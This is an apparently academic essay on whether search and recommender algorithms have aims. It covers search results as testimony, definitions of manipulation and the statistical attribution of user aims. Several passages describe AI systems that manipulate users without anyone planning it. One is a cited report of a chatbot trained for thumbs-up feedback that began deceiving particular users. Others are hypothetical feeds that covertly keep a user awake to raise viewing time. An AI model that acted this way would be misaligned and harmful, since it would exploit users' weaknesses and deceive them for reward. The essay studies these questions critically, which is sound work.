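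The searcher's purpose sometimes determines how results should be ranked. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly said, "Because that's where the money is." A would-be robber who searched the same question would want pages about money, while the priest would want pages about Sutton's character. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that determines how much popularity should count in the ranking.

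Choosing at random doesn't help either, because whoever holds the draw must first decide what to be neutral between. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one of the six names, a Republican will get the interview two times in three. If it draws a party and then a candidate from that party, each party has an even chance, but each Republican has a one-in-eight chance and each Democrat has one in four.

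Some value other than relevance affects the order of search results even when nobody meant to promote one. If engineers leave the weighting to a model trained on clicks, the order will reflect what earlier searchers clicked and the engineers' decision to treat clicks as evidence. In a search about storms, the ranking may then favour famous ones even though nobody at the company, and nothing in the program, aims to make them more famous.

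The choice of weighting may also favour people whom nobody was thinking about. Phillips-Brown considers an operator that picks whichever weighting needs the least computing power. Suppose that this weighting gives popularity a lot of influence, and that Black-run businesses in some city are less popular than white-run ones. The Black-run businesses will appear lower in the results because the operator wanted to save money on computing. Phillips-Brown holds that relevance alone can't settle the ranking and some outside value has to, so the owners of these businesses can reasonably object to the value the operator used, but not to its using one at all.

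## What depends on the answer: everyday talk, trust and manipulation

The owner of a shop near the bottom of the search results might say, "Google doesn't want people to find us." She could mean that the company has something against her, that the program does, or just that her shop is hard to find. We need to know what people mean when they talk this way before we can see how much depends on whether software wants anything.

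### What users say about algorithms

In *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) looked for such talk on Twitter. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, she searched for posts about Facebook's algorithm and contacted 47 people who had written them. Twenty-five agreed to answer questions by email. One was Kayla, a student in New York who had posted about being broke and single and had been looking at nursery decorations for a baby shower gift. Facebook showed her dating apps and pregnancy apps side by side, and she tweeted that it seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight".

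Rachel, a journalist, felt that the algorithm was trying to make decisions for her. Anthony, an art professor, suspected Facebook's management of experimenting with deliberate manipulation. Albert, who works in advertising, had heard that Facebook's year-in-review feature showed a man a picture of his daughter, who had died that year. He concluded that algorithms are "just machines". Among the 25 people, some attributed aims to the program, one attributed them to the company, and one doubted that the feature involved any judgement.

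It is hard to tell how literally they meant it. Kayla knew that Facebook tracked her, and she might just as readily have said that its records put her in four categories. Michael, a musician, said he had no clue what the algorithm was, but he had worked out that a post with no reactions in its first ten minutes or so would get little attention. He could act on that without assuming that Facebook had thoughts. Bucher asked people how they believed the algorithm worked, not whether it had a mind. She also chose people who had already tweeted about it, so her interviews can't show how common this way of talking is. Bucher's *Affective Landscapes* (2018) draws on 35 interviews with social media users, but it too is about when people notice algorithms and how they respond.

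Bucher also cites two studies of whether people know that Facebook filters their feeds. In one, 62.5 per cent of 40 users did not know, and some of them wrongly attributed the contents of their feeds to the habits or intentions of friends and family. In the other, a survey of 464 people, 75 per cent did not think they saw everything their friends posted. We can't tell from either result how many people think the filter has beliefs, which goes well beyond knowing that it exists.

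Researchers who study robots have asked about mental states more directly. Many of them show people pictures of a robot doing something and ask them to choose between a description that uses mental terms and one that doesn't. Someone who chooses "The robot wants the cup" may believe it. She may also be talking the way people talk about characters in a novel, or using "wants" as shorthand for something about motors. She may accept the description only to predict what the robot will do, or she may never have considered whether the robot wants anything.

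Psychologists often say that people can ascribe a mental state without believing that it exists. Viewers of a film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel describe what its moving triangles want, but hardly any of them would say that triangles have desires. It isn't obvious what ascribing a desire amounts to in such cases. Saying that a robot wants something isn't enough, because an actor can say the same words, and neither is running away from it, because people also run from falling rocks. If ascribing a desire to the robot takes more than this, it starts to look a lot like believing that the robot has one.

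In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) finds another gap in the questionnaires, which ask only about beliefs and desires even though the intentional stance also assumes rationality. Suppose the battery light on a robot vacuum cleaner comes on and the robot heads for the kitchen. An owner who thinks it wants to recharge, and expects it to act rationally, will move the bin that is blocking its docking station. If the owner thinks it might do anything at all, there is no particular reason to move the bin, but the answer on the questionnaire would be the same. Datteri's point is philosophical and includes no new survey, but it also applies to Kayla. She tweeted about what Facebook seemed to think, and we don't know whether she used this to predict what it would show her next.

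Better surveys would not settle whether feeds have desires. Even if nine in ten users sincerely believed that their feed wanted them to keep watching, they could all be wrong, because they can't see how the software works. Dennett would ask how well attributing the desire predicts what the feed does, and Searle would ask whether the feed could be conscious. Counting users' opinions answers neither question. Usage does help determine what the word "want" means, though. If people still seriously said that feeds want things after learning how feeds work, anyone who reserves the word for living things would have to explain why. But people also say that a kettle "wants descaling" when they mean only that it needs descaling, so using the word doesn't by itself show that they are attributing a desire.

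### "Google told me"

People who say "Google told me" usually mean that they read something on a page it listed. Narayanan and De Cremer (2022), in *"Google Told Me So!" On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms*, argue that the phrase means more than this. They imagine Betty, who asks her friend Ashish whether climate change is real. Ashish takes his collection of articles, puts the ones he thinks will help her most on top, and hands her the pile without a word. Betty reads the first few and bases her beliefs on them. Ashish has asserted nothing about the climate, but the order he chose has influenced what she believes. A search engine does much the same for millions of people.

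The philosopher Regina Rini calls news that people share on social media "bent testimony". When a friend passes on a story, it may be unclear whether she is vouching for it, because people disagree about what sharing means. Readers mostly take her word for it anyway, until something goes wrong. Narayanan and De Cremer think search results work in a similar way. Users tend to click the first few links, and in one of the studies they cite, people preferred links near the top even when these were plainly less relevant. So even when the list includes many points of view, users in practice end up with one or two claims. They then go from assuming that a page is good for them to assuming that what it says is true. Google encourages this by describing its ranking sometimes in terms of usefulness and sometimes in terms of trustworthiness.

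Users do have other evidence, such as the name of a website. Narayanan and De Cremer compare this to a friend handing you a translucent box and saying there is a beetle inside. You can see something small and dark moving, so you wouldn't believe him if he said it was a butterfly, but you still rely on his word that it's a beetle. Similarly, someone looking up a subject she knows little about can rule out the obviously bad pages, but relies on the ranking to judge the rest.

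Many philosophers would object that testimony needs a speaker who believes what she says and intends to tell somebody. Narayanan and De Cremer reply with two cases inspired by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In the first, a creationist teacher explains evolution to her class without believing it, and her pupils learn about evolution from her. In the second, Betty overhears Ashish telling other people that humans are to blame for recent wildfires, and believes him, although he never meant her to hear. These cases show that a testifier need not believe the particular thing she says, or mean a particular listener to learn it, but they don't show that something with no beliefs at all can testify. The teacher has other beliefs, presumably including some about what her job requires, and Ashish did intend to tell somebody.

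Narayanan and De Cremer don't need the stronger conclusion, since they claim only that people treat rankings as testimony. But they also say we should hold search engines to the standards of other testifiers, including sincerity, and that standard makes it matter whether search engines have beliefs. People rely on a barometer because it has been right before, and if it reads five points too high, they subtract five. If a friend turns out to have lied about one thing, they start to doubt the rest of what she says, because they have learned something about her as well as about that one statement. Sincerity means saying what you believe, so a program without beliefs can only be accurate or inaccurate, not sincere or insincere. The company that runs a search engine can be insincere, for example by telling users that it ranks pages by relevance while favouring its own shopping service.

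Most of their practical advice doesn't depend on Google having beliefs, and would be just as sensible for a barometer. They point out that we apply a double standard. We trust a person less after she gives us a false answer, but when Google gives us one, we rephrase the question and ask again. They suggest that users look further down the list or try another search engine, and that Google make it easy to report errors.

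Narayanan and De Cremer wrote before Google put AI Overviews above its links. A summary that gives a museum's opening time as nine plainly contains a claim, but whose claim it is remains in dispute. If the language model has no beliefs and nobody at Google has thought about the museum, a visitor who finds the doors locked at nine has read a false statement that no person made. She can still complain to Google, which chose to publish it.

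### Manipulation without a manipulator

People trust barometers, but nobody complains that a barometer manipulated them, because the word suggests intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who describe manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting their weaknesses. If they are right that manipulation must be intentional, a feed with no aims can't manipulate anybody.

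The company might still use the feed to manipulate people. Effects of training that nobody planned are harder to classify. Suppose Ana's feed has learned to show her the first half of a two-part story at 10:50 p.m., and she stays up until 12:30 to see how it ends and what comes after. Nobody at the company planned this or has noticed it. If the feed has no aims either, then on this definition nobody manipulated her, even though her evening went as it would have if a programmer had planned it.

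The philosopher Marcia Baron has a less demanding view, on which a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim but need only be reckless about how. A company that wants Ana's viewing time and doesn't care how the feed gets it could therefore count as a manipulator, but a company that had checked carefully and missed the trick would not.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, drops the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and mentions a related view by Pepp and three co-authors. On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative if it has the function of affecting people and the choice of means isn't explained by the goal of showing them reasons. One example is a politician who gives voters excellent arguments only because she has calculated that arguments will win the election. She would have lied if lies had worked better. Klenk argues that YouTube's "watch next" system is similar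 because it selects whatever serves its goal, regardless of whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. In an earlier article, *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk called this kind of influence "careless", but that made manipulators sound lazy, when many of them take great care.

By this standard Ana's feed manipulates her, whether or not anyone intended it. But the account may count too many things as manipulation. A father who sings a lullaby wants his baby to sleep, picks the song that works, and offers no reasons. Klenk could answer that babies can't respond to reasons. But a café owner who plays slow music so that customers will linger is influencing adults, and it seems harsh to call him a manipulator. Klenk accepts that the account needs a fuller description of what revealing reasons involves, and suggests comparing the means someone chose with those they would have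 chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons.

Carroll and colleagues don't commit to one definition of manipulation. They describe four things that a definition might include. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward in training. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't know how it is trying to change her. The fourth is harm. Two feeds can differ on these points even when they behave alike. For example, both might show Ana the first half of the story at ten to eleven, a one-step feed because she is likely to finish that video and a planner because of what she will watch afterwards.

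| | One-step feed | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | To get the next video finished | To keep her watching for the rest of the night |
| Intent to keep her up | No | Yes, if it would drop the story once it stopped keeping people up |
| Covertness | She doesn't know why it chose the story | The same |
| Harm | Lost sleep | The same |
| Manipulation, according to Klenk | Yes | Yes |

The row about intent uses the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed and that Carroll and colleagues recommend as a possible way to measure intent. They explicitly make no claim about whether a system has a mind. They consider intent because a system trying things at random might once, by accident, do something covert, harmful and rewarding, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. For this reason, someone might want to distinguish the two feeds, even though both leave Ana equally tired in the morning.

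They think covertness is probably necessary. On their account, when Ana knows what the feed is doing, it is persuading her if she agrees to it and coercing her if she doesn't. That leaves out the familiar case in which Ana knows the story is there to keep her up, wishes it weren't, and watches it anyway. The feed isn't coercing her, since she can close the app, but it is hardly persuading her either. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* makes a similar point against Susser and his co-authors, that clear cases of manipulation are often not covert.

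Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Ana would have gone to sleep at eleven, she lost an hour and a half of sleep to the feed. If she would have watched television until midnight, she lost half an hour. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people in advance how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, for example, and having the recommender take the answer into account. Ana's own answer then replaces a guess about how she would have spent the evening, but a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason not to ask.

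The accounts differ most clearly on influence that benefits people. In an earlier example, late nights made Ana too tired to open the app for two days, so a feed that planned ahead would bore her into going to bed. That feed has an incentive, has intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, and acts covertly, but she sleeps better for it. This is not manipulation under a definition that requires harm, but it is under Klenk's, because the feed chose dull videos for their effect and not to show her a reason for going to bed. Klenk's verdict has some merit, since a message saying that she tends to skip the app for two days after a late night would have given her the reason and left the choice to her.

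None of this shows that real feeds manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that recommenders have learned to exploit anger and clickbait, and they note that companies have had to deliberately rank such content lower. But they allow that supply and demand may explain part of its spread. Companies adopted long-term objectives partly to get rid of clickbait, but these objectives also make slower kinds of manipulation possible. There is some evidence from chatbots that training on users' reactions can lead to manipulation without anyone planning it. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described training a safety-trained model to earn a thumbs-up from users. Its reward rose, and it also occasionally began to manipulate or deceive particular users.

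### What the feed takes its users to want

Users often talk about what a feed wants, but recommender systems also operate on predictions of what users want. King (2019), in *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, argues that attributing aims to someone can be a moral problem even when the guess is right. He imagines Celina, who has applied for a student job and might sell university merchandise, monitor a car park or do office work. Her parents, who know that she likes new experiences and hates being assertive, decide that she would want the sales job. An administrator who has only seen her photograph decides the same, because he believes that a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention. Most people would object to how the administrator reached his conclusion.

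King calls it presumptuous to attribute an aim to someone mainly because she shares some characteristic with other people, most of whom have that aim. He contrasts this "statistical stance" with Dennett's intentional stance, which tries to make sense of the person herself. Someone who learns that Sara has bought a swimsuit, sunglasses and a shampoo that removes chlorine can conclude from what those things are for that she is going to an outdoor pool. A program can reach the same conclusion without any information about what a swimsuit is, because most people who bought those items went to an outdoor pool. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, also relies on such statistics. It may well be more accurate, and King doesn't deny that people need help choosing.

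He worries about what happens after the guess. People often have only a general aim, such as doing something outdoors. If a friend suggests water skiing, they say yes, and then they want to go water skiing in particular and feel let down if the plan changes to a hike. They would have said yes to the hike if she had suggested it first. The suggestion was more specific than their aim, but nobody complained, and anyone keeping records would count it as a correct guess.

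Suppose 200 people would be equally happy with a baking programme or a gardening programme. The first 100 choose for themselves, and by chance 55 watch baking and 45 watch gardening. The recommender then offers baking to the other 100, who all accept. It has now recorded 155 people watching baking and 45 watching gardening. Baking's share has risen from 55 per cent to nearly 78, which makes the recommender even more likely to offer baking to similar people. The recommender hasn't overridden anyone's taste, but it has led people who might have chosen differently to watch the same programme.

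King admits that it is hard to test whether people accept suggestions this readily, because accepting one doesn't show how specific a person's aim was beforehand. Bucher's interviews show that people don't always accept them. Lena, a graduate student who had moved from rural Texas to New York, was annoyed that Facebook kept showing her conservative news, and posted more about the Democrats in response. She noticed Facebook's guess because it conflicted with what she wanted, while King's cases are ones that nobody notices.

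His argument doesn't require the recommender to have beliefs about anyone. In his view, treating a person as though she has an aim is one way of attributing that aim to her, and a ranking formula can treat her that way. Someone who doubts that machines have minds can therefore accept his whole complaint.

### Blaming the program

Suppose Ana complains about her late nights, and the company replies that the algorithm likes two-part stories. List feared this kind of excuse, which leaves out that people at the company decided to reward the feed for viewing time. Carrigan's *Social ontology matters for how we attribute causality* quotes a passage from a later book by Bucher about a controversy at Facebook. Bucher describes people who blamed bias sometimes on the algorithm and sometimes on the staff, and who lacked the words to say what an algorithm does. Carroll and colleagues do use the word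 "intent" for software, but they insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe. Most American rules against deceptive trading don't require proof of intent in any case.

Avoiding mental language can also mislead people. If Ana's complaint reaches an investigator who thinks that only people have aims, he may look for the engineer who decided to keep viewers awake. He won't find one, and he may conclude that the feed kept Ana up by coincidence. Or the company may remove the two-part stories and consider the matter closed. Someone who thinks of the feed as wanting Ana to stay up will expect it to find another way after the next round of training, perhaps with quizzes that give the answers at midnight, and will check her bedtime again in a month. An engineer could predict this from the objective, but the people who complain about feeds are seldom engineers. They could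 say that the company trains the feed to increase viewing time and the feed has learned that unfinished stories do this. The investigator would then know whom to call and what to look for.
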